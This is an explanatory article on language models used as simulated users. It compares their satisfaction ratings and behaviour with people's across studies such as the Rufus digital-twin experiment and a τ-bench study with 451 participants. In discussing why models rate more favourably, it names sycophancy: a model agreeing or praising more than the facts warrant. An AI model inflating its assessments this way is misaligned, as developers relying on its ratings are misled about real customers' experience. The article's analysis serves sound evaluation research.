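# Satisfaction ratings by simulated users: why language-model agents often rate tasks more favourably than people do

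## How a simulated user comes to give a satisfaction rating

A simulated user is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, instructed to act as a person using an AI assistant or a website. Developers use simulated users to test their products. The model plays a customer while the assistant does its job, and afterwards it often fills in the satisfaction survey that a human customer would get. Chi, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *COGENT*, name Aaru, Artificial Societies, Simile and Viewpoints.ai among the firms that sell simulated users, audiences or populations.

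The resulting ratings are often more favourable than people's. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 451 people and 31 language models the same customer-service tasks, and the models' feedback was generally more favourable. However, in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) report that simulated shoppers rated their satisfaction more conservatively than real shoppers did.

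### From persona to survey

Suppose an online shop has built an assistant that handles returns and wants to know what customers will think of it. A developer writes a persona prompt and a goal for the simulated user. The persona prompt describes the user's background, character and manner of speaking. Here, the user is Ruth, a 61-year-old retired bus driver who types short messages and dislikes repeating herself. Her goal is to get a refund to her card for a kettle that stopped heating after three weeks, and to accept a replacement only if a refund is impossible. The assistant sees neither the prompt nor the goal. It has the shop's returns policy and a set of tools, which are small programs that let it look up an order or issue a refund.

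The model writes Ruth's opening message, perhaps a line saying that the kettle is dead. The assistant asks for an order number. The developer's software adds that reply to the transcript and feeds the whole transcript back to the model together with the persona and the goal, and the model writes Ruth's next message. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, write each of these steps as a draw from a probability distribution:

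$$y_t \sim \pi_u(\cdot \mid I, S, H_{t-1})$$

Here $y_t$ is the user's message at turn $t$, $\pi_u$ is the simulated user, $I$ is what the user knows and wants, $S$ is the user's writing style, and $H_{t-1}$ is the conversation so far. The simulated user has no other information except what the model learned in training. If the prompt does not mention that Ruth has already spent an hour on the phone to the shop, that hour cannot affect what the simulated user writes. Dou and colleagues also stress that the simulated user and the assistant must have different information, since an assistant that knew everything Ruth knew could finish the task without talking to her.

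The simulated user also ends the conversation. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of airline and retail customer-service tasks that several later studies build on, the model playing the customer produces a fixed stop signal once its business is finished. One customer has a water bottle to return and some furniture to exchange, and is described as "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The simulated customer sees the assistant's messages but not its use of the shop's database. Commercial tools are set up in much the same way. In Google Cloud's *Simulate agent behavior*, a test case consists of an opening message and a hidden plan that describes the user's goals and how the user should react to certain questions.

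After Ruth's conversation ends, the software sends the model the survey and asks it to answer as Ruth. The model returns a satisfaction rating, such as 4 out of 5, and perhaps a one-sentence comment. This rating counts as a self-report because the rater took part in the conversation, whereas a score from someone who only read the conversation is a third-party rating.

The same procedure works on a website with no assistant in it. *UXAgent* (2025), a system by Yuxuan Lu and colleagues, starts from one sample persona and a target mix of demographic groups, and generates as many further personas as the researcher wants. It gives each persona to an agent, a language model that can click, type, go back a page and close the browser. A fast loop reads the page, plans and acts while a slower one writes reflections and stray thoughts, and both store their notes in a shared memory. Lu and colleagues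 made 60 personas, spread evenly over three gender groups and five income brackets, and gave each agent the instruction "buy a jacket" on a mock shopping site. Forty-five bought something, spending an average of 57.50 dollars, and the other fifteen quit. A session took about nine actions at roughly eight seconds each.

After the session, a researcher opens a chat window loaded with one agent's persona, actions and notes, and can ask the agent about its decisions or have it complete a standard usability questionnaire. The agent's answers are therefore based on a written record of the session. Five user-experience researchers who tried the system gave the data 3 out of 5 for realism and 3.4 for helpfulness. Lu and colleagues recommend *UXAgent* for rehearsing a study before real participants arrive, not as a substitute for them.

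### Why developers do this, and the two jobs involved

The most obvious reason to use simulated users is that they cost less than people. Dou and colleagues spent around 10,000 dollars collecting 909 conversations between people and assistants, which lasted more than 20 minutes on average, and they put the cost of their simulated users at under 3% of human evaluation. Simulated users also save time. Sun and colleagues point out that a conventional user study takes weeks to plan, recruit for and analyse, while developers may change an assistant weekly or even daily. Simulated studies are also easier to repeat, because a developer can rerun the prompt for a simulated user such as Ruth at any time, whereas it is hard to bring back the same group of people for each new version of a product.

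*A Review of Experiments with Synthetic Users*, by Lewis and Sauro, adds that simulated users give researchers access to groups who are rare or expensive to recruit. It also records the standing objection that simulated users have no lived experience, so their answers may be shallow, or plausible but wrong.

A simulated user generates the user's side of the conversation and evaluates the assistant, two jobs that Zhou and colleagues distinguish. Either can raise the rating. If the model playing Ruth supplies her order number, postcode and preferred refund method in the first message, the conversation goes more smoothly than it would with a less organised real customer, and a higher score may be fair for that conversation. Alternatively, the conversation may be just as awkward as a real one, but the model gives it a 4 where a person would give a 3. This is leniency, a higher score for the same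 conversation. A developer cannot tell from the final rating alone which of these has happened.

Dou and colleagues use one model to talk to the assistant and another to rate the result. Richards and Wessel (2025), in *Bridging HCI and AI Research for the Evaluation of Conversational SE Assistants*, propose something similar for assistants that help programmers. Their simulated user would talk to the assistant and comment on the conversation in words, and a separate model would give numerical ratings based on the persona and a list of criteria. They considered it unclear at the time whether simulated users could give reliable numerical ratings at all.

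### What the survey is about

"Satisfaction" can refer to at least four things, and Ruth might feel differently about each.

A satisfaction rating can reflect the user's own choice or result, such as whether she was right to hold out for a refund when the shop offered a newer kettle. In a shopping task, this is the product the user picked, and Sun and colleagues had participants rate their satisfaction with the final outcome separately. A simulated user answering such a question is partly judging its own choice.

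Whether the task was completed is closer to a matter of fact. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an assistant's message that a flight is booked from an actual reservation in the database. Similarly, Ruth can read that her refund is on its way, but she cannot see whether the assistant issued it. A human customer could not tell either, until the money failed to arrive.

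Ratings can also cover the quality of the assistant's service. The survey that Zhou and colleagues used has separate questions on efficiency, the number of clarifying questions, the effort of answering them, how human the assistant seemed and how smoothly the exchange went, plus an overall performance score.

Zhou and colleagues ask raters whether they would use the agent again if they met similar problems in life. To answer, a person has to predict their own behaviour. A simulated user such as Ruth has no future behaviour to predict, because she will never have another kettle to return.

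A task can easily fail despite good service. If Ruth's kettle is 40 days old and the shop accepts returns for 30, a good assistant will politely refuse the return and explain why. Zhou and colleagues include a separate answer for tasks ruled out by a clearly explained policy, so that these aren't counted as ordinary failures. Ruth could also get her refund but receive poor service, for example if the assistant asks for her order number three times. Averaging all the answers into one satisfaction score would hide these differences, along with any evidence of where simulated users and people disagree.

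### Likert scales and the satisfaction gap

Most of these surveys use Likert items, named after the psychologist Rensis Likert, who introduced the method in 1932. A Likert item is a statement with a row of ordered answers, typically five, from "strongly disagree" (1) to "strongly agree" (5). Strictly speaking, a Likert scale is the sum or average of several such items, though many people use the term for any row of ordered options.

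A known weakness of this format is that some respondents agree with whatever statement they are shown. Survey designers guard against this by including items where agreement indicates a worse experience. Sun and colleagues, for instance, asked whether the conversation with Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus "felt engaging" and whether the interaction was "mentally demanding". A rater who strongly agrees with every item will report both high engagement and high mental effort.

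The satisfaction gap is the simulated users' mean rating minus the human mean, on the same question and the same tasks. Say five simulated users and five people each return the kettle and score the assistant from 1 to 5:

Means: simulated users (4 + 4 + 5 + 3 + 4) / 5 = 4.0; people (2 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 3) / 5 = 3.0

Satisfaction gap: 4.0 − 3.0 = +1.0

A positive gap means that the simulated users gave higher ratings than people did. Taking a mean assumes that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, which is not obviously true. The significance of a one-point gap also depends on the question's scale. One point is a quarter of the distance from 1 to 5, but half the distance on the human-likeness question in Zhou and colleagues' survey, which offers only "no", "partially" and "yes". Their question about the number of clarifying questions runs from "too few" through "about right"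 to "too many", so a higher number does not mean a more favourable rating.

Simulated users' ratings differ from people's in level rather than order. Lewis and Sauro cite an experiment in which a model's moral judgements correlated with people's at 0.95, although many of the average ratings were far apart. A developer can still use simulated ratings to tell which of two assistants is better, provided the gap is about the same for both, but not to tell whether customers will be satisfied.

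People also differ from one another in how they rate similar interactions. Dou and colleagues found 186 pairs of participants who had worked on the same writing topic with the same assistant. In 78.5% of the pairs the two people gave different ratings, and in 41.9% their ratings were more than one point apart on a ten-point scale. A simulated user could therefore match the human average exactly and still represent any particular person poorly.

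### What a 4 from a simulated user means

Zhou and colleagues instruct survey respondents to answer "based on your experience with the agent". A human participant can think back over the last several minutes, but it is less clear what the phrase refers to for a language model. Whether language models have experiences of any kind is an open question, and their survey answers are weak evidence on it, because a model trained on a great deal of human writing could produce plausible answers either way. The rating can be interpreted in two ways that do not depend on the answer to that question.

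The 4 can be read as a prediction that a person like Ruth would answer 4 after a conversation like this. Researchers can check the prediction by asking such people, and any satisfaction gap is then an error. This is the natural reading for a digital twin, a simulated user that researchers build from one real participant's profile so that they can compare the two as a pair.

On the other reading, the 4 is a judgement of the transcript, such as "the assistant was polite, followed the policy and got the refund through". A gap between simulated and human ratings might then be a disagreement in which the people are not always right. Ruth's human counterparts may have marked the assistant down for a correct refusal, or for a long wait between messages, which a bare transcript does not show.

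The instructions often don't make clear whether the model should answer as the customer or as an evaluator of the assistant. Sun and colleagues asked their simulated shoppers to stay in character as a particular customer and also to evaluate the assistant's performance from the record of the session. These tasks differ slightly, and a model could do well at one and badly at the other.

Chi and colleagues object that a model told to "act frustrated" will write text that reports frustration, but nothing connects that report to what the simulated user does next. In their own system, frustration is a stored value that later steps use. In one demonstration, a simulated user that started with low frustration tried again when a report would not open, and succeeded. With high initial frustration, it tried once and then decided to ask for help. A rating from such a system could at least reflect a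 state that affected behaviour during the session. When Chi and colleagues compared seven simulated states, including effort and frustration, with the self-reports of 42 people, the pattern of relations between the states was similar (a rank correlation of 0.86), but the strength of those relations and the states' links to behaviour did not match. It also remains unclear whether a simulated user feels anything, even when a stored value changes its behaviour.

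Three things might explain why simulated users so often give higher ratings than people do. The first is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree, praise or please more than the facts warrant, which would raise its rating of the assistant. The second is a lack of stakes. A simulated user has no money, time or goods to lose, so bad service does it no harm. The third is self-assessment bias, the tendency to judge one's own work or choices more favourably than an independent judge would. This could affect the rating because the simulated user is judging choices it made and a conversation it half wrote.

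## Rating one's own choice: a shopping experiment whose text and figures disagree

If self-assessment bias were strong, a simulated shopper should be especially satisfied with a product it chose itself. In 2025, Sun and colleagues had digital twins repeat 40 people's shopping tasks and fill in the same survey. The twins were less satisfied with their products than the people were with theirs. However, the paper is awkward to cite for this result because one passage states the opposite.

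### Eighty sessions and eighty repeats

Sun and colleagues recruited 50 people in the United States, of whom 40 finished every task and survey. Participants first spent about 15 minutes on questions about their background, shopping habits and personality, and wrote a few sentences about their daily routine. They then shopped with Rufus, the shopping assistant that Amazon renamed Alexa for Shopping in May 2026. Each person had one practical task and one that was more a matter of taste. One group looked for a monitor under 400 dollars and an outfit for a green-themed summer wedding, and the other looked for an 800-dollar office chair and a waterproof hiking jacket. Participants put each product they chose in the basket but did not have to buy it.

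Sun and colleagues ran the twins through *UXAgent*, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. They set the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, to a low 0.2. The twins used the real Amazon site but read it as simplified page code, which kept product titles, buttons and Rufus's replies but dropped most of the visual design. Each twin answered the survey after each task.

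| | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the chosen product, 1 to 5 (standard deviation) | 4.5 (0.91) | 3.97 (0.59) |
| Messages to Rufus per session | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Words in the first message | 14.8 | 7.8 |
| Recommended products clicked | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Related questions clicked | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Share of picks that duplicated another pick in the group | 23% | 45% |

The twins' conversations were about as long as people's, but the twins began with shorter messages and looked at more products. Sun and colleagues also report that twins and people agreed well on whether to buy (an F1 score of 0.9, where 1 is perfect). This is a weak test because every person bought something, so a twin that always bought would have scored 1.

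### Who was more satisfied

Sun and colleagues report an average satisfaction rating of 4.5 for people and 3.97 for the twins, and their significance test later in the paper shows that people were more satisfied with the product they picked (p < 0.001). Yet after giving the twins' average, they write that the twins show "a tendency to evaluate outcomes more positively than human participants". The conclusion states in consecutive sentences that people reported higher satisfaction and that the twins "systematically overestimated satisfaction and helpfulness".

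The figures are enough to redo the calculation. The satisfaction gap is

$$3.97 - 4.5 = -0.53$$

To see how large that is relative to the ordinary variation between ratings, divide it by the pooled standard deviation of the two groups:

$$d = \frac{-0.53}{\sqrt{(0.91^2 + 0.59^2)/2}} = \frac{-0.53}{0.77} \approx -0.7$$

This is a fairly large difference by the usual conventions in psychology. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, compares the gap with its standard error. With 80 sessions a side:

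$$t = \frac{-0.53}{\sqrt{0.91^2/80 + 0.59^2/80}} = \frac{-0.53}{0.121} \approx -4.4$$

If people and twins were equally satisfied on average, a gap this large would occur by chance about twice in 100,000 tries. The 95% confidence interval is about −0.77 to −0.29.

That calculation treats the 80 human ratings as independent, but each person supplied two, and someone who is easily pleased will probably be pleased twice. In the worst case, the second rating adds no information, which leaves 40 ratings in each group. The t-value then falls to about −3.1 and the p-value rises to about 0.003, which is weaker than the published result but still leaves the direction fairly secure. Sun and colleagues also describe their tests as paired but label the results as Welch's, a test that ignores the pairing of each person with a twin. A paired test needs the individual differences, so its result can't be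 calculated from the published averages.

The sentence saying that the twins were more positive therefore looks like a mistake. It may be left over from what Sun and colleagues expected to find, since their description of the analysis gives "agents consistently rating satisfaction higher" as an example of what the tests would detect. Or they may have been comparing 3.97 with the middle of the scale, against which it does look favourable.

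A later account, *What 40 real shoppers and their AI doubles revealed* (Bhatia, 2026), supports the figures. It draws on a conversation with Dakuo Wang, a co-author of the paper, and reports that people rated their final product significantly higher than the twins did. The experiment's data do not support the claim that simulated users overrate their own choices, although the sentence in the text does.

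### Who preferred Rufus to ordinary search

The paper also gives contradictory results for a survey item that asked whether the shopper preferred the assistant to "traditional search or manual browsing". According to the passage's heading, the twins preferred Rufus. According to the text below it, people were significantly more likely than the twins to prefer Rufus (p < 0.001), and the twins underrated its advantage over ordinary search.

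This one is harder to resolve, because the text gives no averages to check. The written comments fit the heading better. The twins often compared Rufus favourably with manual search, while several people complained that they could see fewer products at a time than when browsing for themselves. But comments and ratings can disagree, as they do for satisfaction, and Bhatia gives no result for this item. It is safest not to cite the experiment for either answer.

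### Where the twins were more positive

The twins' written answers were much more uniformly favourable than people's. The twins described Rufus's recommendations as "curated" and well organised, expected to use such assistants more in future, and rarely mentioned a problem. People also praised Rufus, and one compared it to a personal shopper, but they had complaints too. Rufus showed one participant clothes for the wrong gender. Others worried that it might be steering them towards sponsored products, or said they would use it again only if its recommendations became more transparent.

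Wang's explanation, as Bhatia reports it, is that the twins are too obedient. People misclicked, looked at things outside their budget and opened pages out of curiosity, while the twins stayed within the task. Staying on task gives a shopper fewer chances to be annoyed, so some of the missing frustration may come from how the session went rather than how the twin judged it.

Most of the numerical ratings did not differ significantly. Sun and colleagues name five of these: how well Rufus's answers matched the query, coherence, enjoyment, helpfulness and trust (all p > 0.1). This is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because if these items varied about as much as satisfaction did, the study could easily have missed a real difference of a quarter of a point.

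The twins may also have been given people's post-task feedback. Sun and colleagues list it among the materials they used to match each twin to its person, and Bhatia likewise says the twins were built from all the data collected, including the evaluation after the session. However, the sample persona in the paper contains only background, preferences and the task. If any of the feedback did reach the twins, some of the agreement between their ratings and people's would be unsurprising.

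### People chose for themselves

The simplest explanation for the negative gap is that people knew what they liked. Only 1.3% of the pairs (one in 80) picked the same product, so the two satisfaction averages describe almost entirely different sets of products. A person looking for a wedding outfit can see a green dress and know at once that she would wear it. Her twin has only a description of her and a list of requirements. It can check that the dress is green and costs less than 200 dollars, but the persona may contain nothing that would lead it to rate the dress highly.

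A richer persona might not fix this. Wang and Siu (2026), in *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, built simulated users from in-depth interviews with office workers and asked both groups to evaluate ideas for AI products. The simulated users' answers resembled the workers' answers as a whole but did not reproduce those of the individual workers they were based on.

If taste explains the gap, the gap should be wider for outfits and jackets than for monitors and chairs, where specifications matter more. Sun and colleagues report one satisfaction figure for all the tasks together, so their published results don't show whether the gap differed in this way.

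Taste also explains the human ratings better than the twins' ratings. It gives people a reason to answer 5, but it is less clear why a twin that had met every requirement in its instructions would answer only 4. Perhaps a model gives 4 to a product that meets the requirements but has no other appeal.

### People think better of what they have chosen

Choosing the product may also have made people like it more. Psychologists call this tendency choice-supportive bias. The standard experiment dates from 1956, when Jack Brehm had people rate a set of objects, choose between two of them and then rate them all again. According to Chen and Risen's *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, people usually rate the chosen object higher than before and the rejected one lower. The traditional explanation is cognitive dissonance: giving up something attractive is uncomfortable, and people reduce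 the discomfort by deciding they didn't want it much anyway.

Chen and Risen argued that the experiment would produce this pattern even if choosing changed nothing. Suppose a man rates two jackets at 7 each, though on most days he would give the blue one 7.5 and the grey one 6.5. Asked to choose, he will probably take the blue. When he rates them again, the blue one will probably come out ahead, even though his taste has not changed. He already preferred the blue jacket, and his choice reflected that preference, which his first ratings were too imprecise to show.

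Psychologists have since tried to design experiments without this flaw. In blind-choice experiments, people choose without knowing which option is which, so their choice cannot reveal an existing preference. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, note that the effect has also appeared in these experiments, and show that Chen and Risen's mathematical result is incorrect as stated, though a version of it holds in a special case. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, take the flaw more seriously and complain that researchers kept publishing studies with the old design. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled experiments that avoid the flaw and concluded that choosing does change preferences.

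The effect may depend on making the choice oneself. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes a study in which people rated holiday destinations more highly after choosing them, both immediately and three years later, but not when a computer had made the choice.

The effect is probably small, and not every experiment finds it. In *Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression*, 44 people made blind choices between landscape pictures they liked equally, and the gap between their ratings of the chosen and rejected pictures did not widen. *Does choice change preferences?* lists further weaknesses in the earlier experiments, including unreliable measures of preference, deception and choices with no real consequences. Choices in the Rufus tasks also have no real consequences.

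Timing is another complication, since people filled in the Rufus survey just after shopping. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes two older experiments with different results on how quickly the effect appears. Frey and colleagues found it for books both immediately after the choice and half an hour later. For jobs, Walster found no change at first, then regret after four minutes, a preference for the chosen job after fifteen, and no effect after ninety.

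Choice-supportive bias could therefore account for part of the half-point gap, but probably not most of it. Sun and colleagues did not ask for ratings before the choice, so their data can't distinguish liking created by the choice from liking that was already there. To contribute to the gap, the bias would also have to be stronger in people than in models, because Zhuang, Cao and colleagues found in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* that language models sometimes favour their own earlier choices too.

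### The twins mostly answered 4

The third explanation concerns how models use rating scales. Because the ratings are whole numbers from 1 to 5, the averages and standard deviations limit what the individual ratings can have been. Any rating other than 4 is at least one point away from it, and the twins' ratings had a mean squared difference from 4 of about 0.35, so at least about 65% of them must have been exactly 4. At most one in six was a 5. Among people, at least about six in ten ratings must have been 5s. Some must also have been 3 or lower, because a mixture of only 4s and 5s cannot have a standard deviation above about 0.5.

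So the twins lacked both the delighted shoppers and the disappointed ones. Their standard deviation was 65% of the human figure, and other researchers have found similar or greater narrowing. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of 37 models answering questionnaires about work, reports that the typical model's spread was about half that of people, even with instructions designed to discourage socially desirable answers. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) attributes the narrow spread in earlier studies to asking models directly for a number, which tends to produce a "typical" answer. The low temperature in the Rufus experiment may also have contributed. In *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses* (2025), answers were more varied at a temperature of 0.5 than at 0.

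The evidence that models avoid the top of the scale is mixed, and a narrow spread alone does not show that they do. In support, *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, a later model from the same company as the twins' model, tends to favour middle answers on questions about values. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) compared ratings that a model assigned to 345 written answers with ratings that software calculated from each answer's similarity to reference statements. The model's ratings were systematically lower, and their errors varied much less. This resembles the twins' results, in which comments were glowing but scores stayed near 4.

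*Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) provides similar evidence from the low end of the scale. Its simulated respondents included some described as not having used the internet in the past month. On questions about computers, these respondents chose the lowest answer 17% of the time and the one above it 75% of the time, whereas people in the same position chose the lowest answer 78% of the time. The simulated answers apparently reflected the persona but still tended to avoid the end of the scale.

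By contrast, *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses* found that models' average ratings were more extreme than people's. Where people gave high ratings, the models' averages were even higher. This would not happen if models always avoided high scores, so whether they do must depend on the model, the questions or the prompt.

Of the three explanations, only a habit of answering 4 would also help explain why simulated users so often seem generous elsewhere. A rater who answers 4 almost regardless of what happened will look lenient where people average 3, as in the kettle example, and harsh where they average 4.5. If the twins have this habit, their lower satisfaction would reflect how happy people were with their products more than how the twins judged theirs.

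An experiment could check this by swapping the products. Each person would rate the item their twin had picked, without being told who chose it, and each twin would rate the person's pick. If people's ratings fell towards 4 for the twins' picks, taste or the act of choosing would explain much of the gap. If people still mostly answered 5 while the twins answered 4 for both products, the likelier explanation would be how the twins use the scale.

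## Rating the assistant: 451 people and 31 simulated users on the same tasks

The twins in the Rufus experiment gave lower satisfaction ratings than people did, but they were rating a product. When simulated users rate the assistant, they mostly give higher satisfaction ratings than people do. In the customer-service study by Zhou and colleagues, the model whose ratings they examined most closely rated the quality of the service higher than people did, but was slightly stricter about whether the assistant had finished the job.

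### Who talked to the assistant, and who rated it

Zhou and colleagues used 165 τ-bench tasks, 115 about online orders and 50 about flights. They recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies. Each participant read a description of a customer to play and what that customer wanted, such as a one-way ticket from New York to Seattle. Participants typed messages to the assistant one at a time, ended the conversation when they thought the task was finished, and then filled in the survey, which had eight rated questions with three to five answer options each and two questions that asked for examples and suggestions. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, which gave 495 conversations. The assistant was always GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025.

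Thirty-one language models played the same customers with the same assistant. Eighteen were commercial models, nine were open models, and four were specialised models trained to simulate users or to sound more human.

For the comparison of ratings, however, the models scored conversations that people had held, so each transcript has a self-report from the participant and a third-party rating from a model. Because both ratings are of the same conversation, any difference between them is leniency. The model wrote none of the conversation, so it cannot have been favouring its own work. When a developer asks simulated users to rate their own conversations, the ratings include this leniency plus any increase that comes from those conversations going more smoothly.

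The human participants were also playing customers. They spent real time on the task, but none of them missed a flight or lost a refund, and a customer with a genuine problem might have been angrier or more relieved. The difference between a model's ratings and theirs may therefore not match the difference between a model's ratings and those of real customers.

Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-5 to filter the sessions. It scored how well each person had played the part and whether the survey answers seemed thoughtful and true to the conversation, and only sessions that passed were kept. They checked the filter against 51 sessions that one of them had labelled by hand. GPT-5 passed 34 of the 40 sessions labelled good and 2 of the other 11. The filter could have excluded participants who were furious about a conversation that looked fine in the transcript. If it affected the ratings at all,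 it probably made people's answers look more like a model's and so narrowed the gap between people and simulated users.

### Generous about the service, strict about the result

Zhou and colleagues give detailed results for GPT-5.1, another late-2025 OpenAI model, because its overall agreement with people was close to the group's average. The last column of the table divides each difference by the distance between the lowest and highest answers, on the assumption that neighbouring answers are one point apart.

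| Survey question | Number of answers | GPT-5.1's mean minus people's | Share of the scale's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agent feel human-like? | 3 | +1.11 | +55% |
| Would you use it again? | 5 | +0.83 | +21% |
| Overall performance | 5 | about +0.7 | +18% |
| Did it complete the task? | 5 | −0.15 | −4% |

The 1.11-point gap in human-likeness ratings is large for a scale that runs from 1 ("no") to 3 ("yes"). It is only possible if people averaged below 1.9 and GPT-5.1 averaged above 2.1, which puts their averages on opposite sides of "partially" (2).

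Some of this may be because the chat window showed people some of the assistant's intermediate reasoning and tool use. A few participants complained that this made its replies long-winded. Seeing database searches also makes it harder to feel that you are talking to a person. A model that reads the finished transcript doesn't have to wait through these steps as they happen.

The task-completion figure also needs caution because of how its five answers are ordered. The first is "no" because of a policy the agent clearly explained, and the second is "no" because the task failed. If the answers are numbered in that order, a correct refusal scores lower than a plain failure. A difference as small as 0.15 could depend on how many refusals there were and which of the two answers each rater chose for them.

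Still, GPT-5.1's higher ratings seem to depend on the question. It gave higher ratings than people did when asked for an impression, but not when the answer could be checked against the transcript, such as whether the customer got what they came for. On those questions its ratings were perhaps even lower than people's. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models are simply optimistic, since an optimistic rater should give higher ratings on both kinds of question.

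Models may be less lenient when the transcript gives them evidence to judge by. A model can compare the customer's request with what the assistant said it had done, but nothing in a transcript settles whether the assistant felt human. Another possibility is that the model gives roughly the same, fairly favourable answer to everything, a habit that might also explain the Rufus ratings. Its answers would then look generous on human-likeness because people were unimpressed. Differences between averages cannot separate these explanations. Comparing the ratings one conversation at a time would help, because it would show whether GPT-5.1's scores fell when the participant had been unhappy.

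GPT-5.1 may also favour writing that resembles its own, since the assistant it was rating came from the same company. Zhou and colleagues report that other models generally show similar patterns, so such a preference would be an incomplete explanation. The figures they publish for all 31 models don't show whether each model rated too harshly or too generously, because they measure only the average distance from people's ratings. That distance ranges from 22% of the scale for Claude 3 Haiku to 38% for one of the specialised models, with GPT-5.1 at 28%.

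### Leniency when nobody took part

GPT-5.1 differed from the participants both in being a model and in having only read the conversation. A person who only read it might also have given higher ratings. To separate the effects of these two differences, people and models would both have to rate conversations they had no part in.

Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, come close to this. A panel of three people read 150 conversations from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7 without knowing whether the assistant had succeeded. The researchers also had a language model rate conversations as a shopper who could see only the messages. The conversations came from one assistant run in 12 configurations, some deliberately impaired. The model's average rating was higher than the panel's in 11 of the 12. The differences average about 0.6 points, a tenth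 of the scale. The comparison is imperfect because the panel read only a sample of the conversations that the model rated.

Claude Opus 4.8 also gave satisfied ratings more often than the panel did. It rated 84 conversations at least 5 out of 7, while the panel rated 40 that highly, apparently from the same set of 150. Even so, the model's ratings put the conversations in much the same order as the panel's (a rank correlation of 0.85).

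Models can therefore be more lenient than people even when those people also only read the conversations. The gap of a tenth of the scale is smaller than GPT-5.1's 18% on overall performance. Taking part might have made people stricter, but the two comparisons also used different models, questions and conversations.

### How the simulated customers behaved

The simulated users' own conversations show the other half of the problem, which is how they treated the assistant. Zhou and colleagues counted features of the customer's messages. The table shows their figures for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on the full set of tasks, and for the newer GPT-5-mini on a set of 50. It has two columns for people, one for each set of tasks.

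| Share of the customer's messages | People, all tasks | GPT-4o | People, 50 tasks | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | – | – |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% | 11% | 44% |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 6% | 7% |
| Changes of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | 12% | 8% |

Politeness is the clearest difference. Both models used words such as "please", "thanks" and "sorry" at least three times as often as people did. They were also wordier. In one task, the customer has to return an air purifier. The participant gave a name and postcode without putting them in a sentence, was unsure which order it was, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the details in complete sentences, confirmed the item, order number and refund method in one message, thanked the assistant, and finished in three turns.

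Simulated users also tended to disclose details sooner, so the assistant had less to find out. GPT-5-mini wrote 43% of its words in its first two messages, compared with 32% for people. UserLM-8B, one of the specialised models, averaged 4.8 identifiers, such as order numbers or email addresses, per message, compared with 2.6 for people.

When something went wrong, people were more likely than simulated users to push back. In one airline task, the assistant pulled up the wrong booking, and the participant curtly told it so more than once. The customer simulated by GPT-4o also ran into confusion over the same bookings, but apologised, asked for help and suggested going ahead with adding bags to one of them. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated users generally used less accusatory language than people, some of whom called the assistant's fees "ridiculous".

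Changes of approach are less consistent across simulated users. GPT-4o proposed an alternative more than twice as often as people did, which looks like a customer working around the assistant's mistakes. GPT-5-mini proposed alternatives less often than people, so simulated users are not generally quicker to change course.

These counts rely on word lists and text patterns, which are crude. The word "instead" is one sign of a change of approach, so a participant who opened by asking to swap a luggage set for a red one "instead" would probably be counted, even though they hadn't changed their plan. The measures of frustration and blame cover every message, whether or not the assistant had just made a mistake. They also don't record what the frustration is about. GPT-5-mini used emotional language as often as people did on the 50 tasks, in 1.3% of messages. In one GPT-4o conversation, a customer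 who cannot be identified wonders whether they are cursed with bad luck. A word list may well count that as frustration, although the customer doesn't blame the assistant.

### How often the assistant succeeded

GPT-5.2 passed the benchmark's test in 63.6% of conversations with people as customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose models as customers, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode". A company that relied on that model would expect the assistant to fail about 22 customers in 100, when by this test it failed about 36 in 100 with people.

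Some of the 14-point difference may come from how closely the customers followed their instructions, rather than from how polite and well organised they were. The test requires one exact outcome, so a participant who misread the instructions or chose a different payment card could fail it even if the assistant made no mistake. Language models are good at following a long list of instructions exactly.

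An independent study, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller difference using GPT-4o as the assistant on 18 retail tasks. It used three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, defined by how many times, from zero to five, the assistant had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer. This selection set the average success rate with simulated customers at 50%. With participants in the United States, it was 45.2%.

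That modest difference combines larger ones in both directions. On tasks where the assistant had succeeded with the simulated customer in three attempts out of five, it succeeded with only 39.0% of people. On tasks where it had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. Selection partly explains the second result, because a task with a one-in-five chance of success will fail five times in a row about a third of the time and then look impossible. Even so, a simulated customer does not make every task easier, and how much it inflates the assistant's success rate depends on which tasks are in the test.

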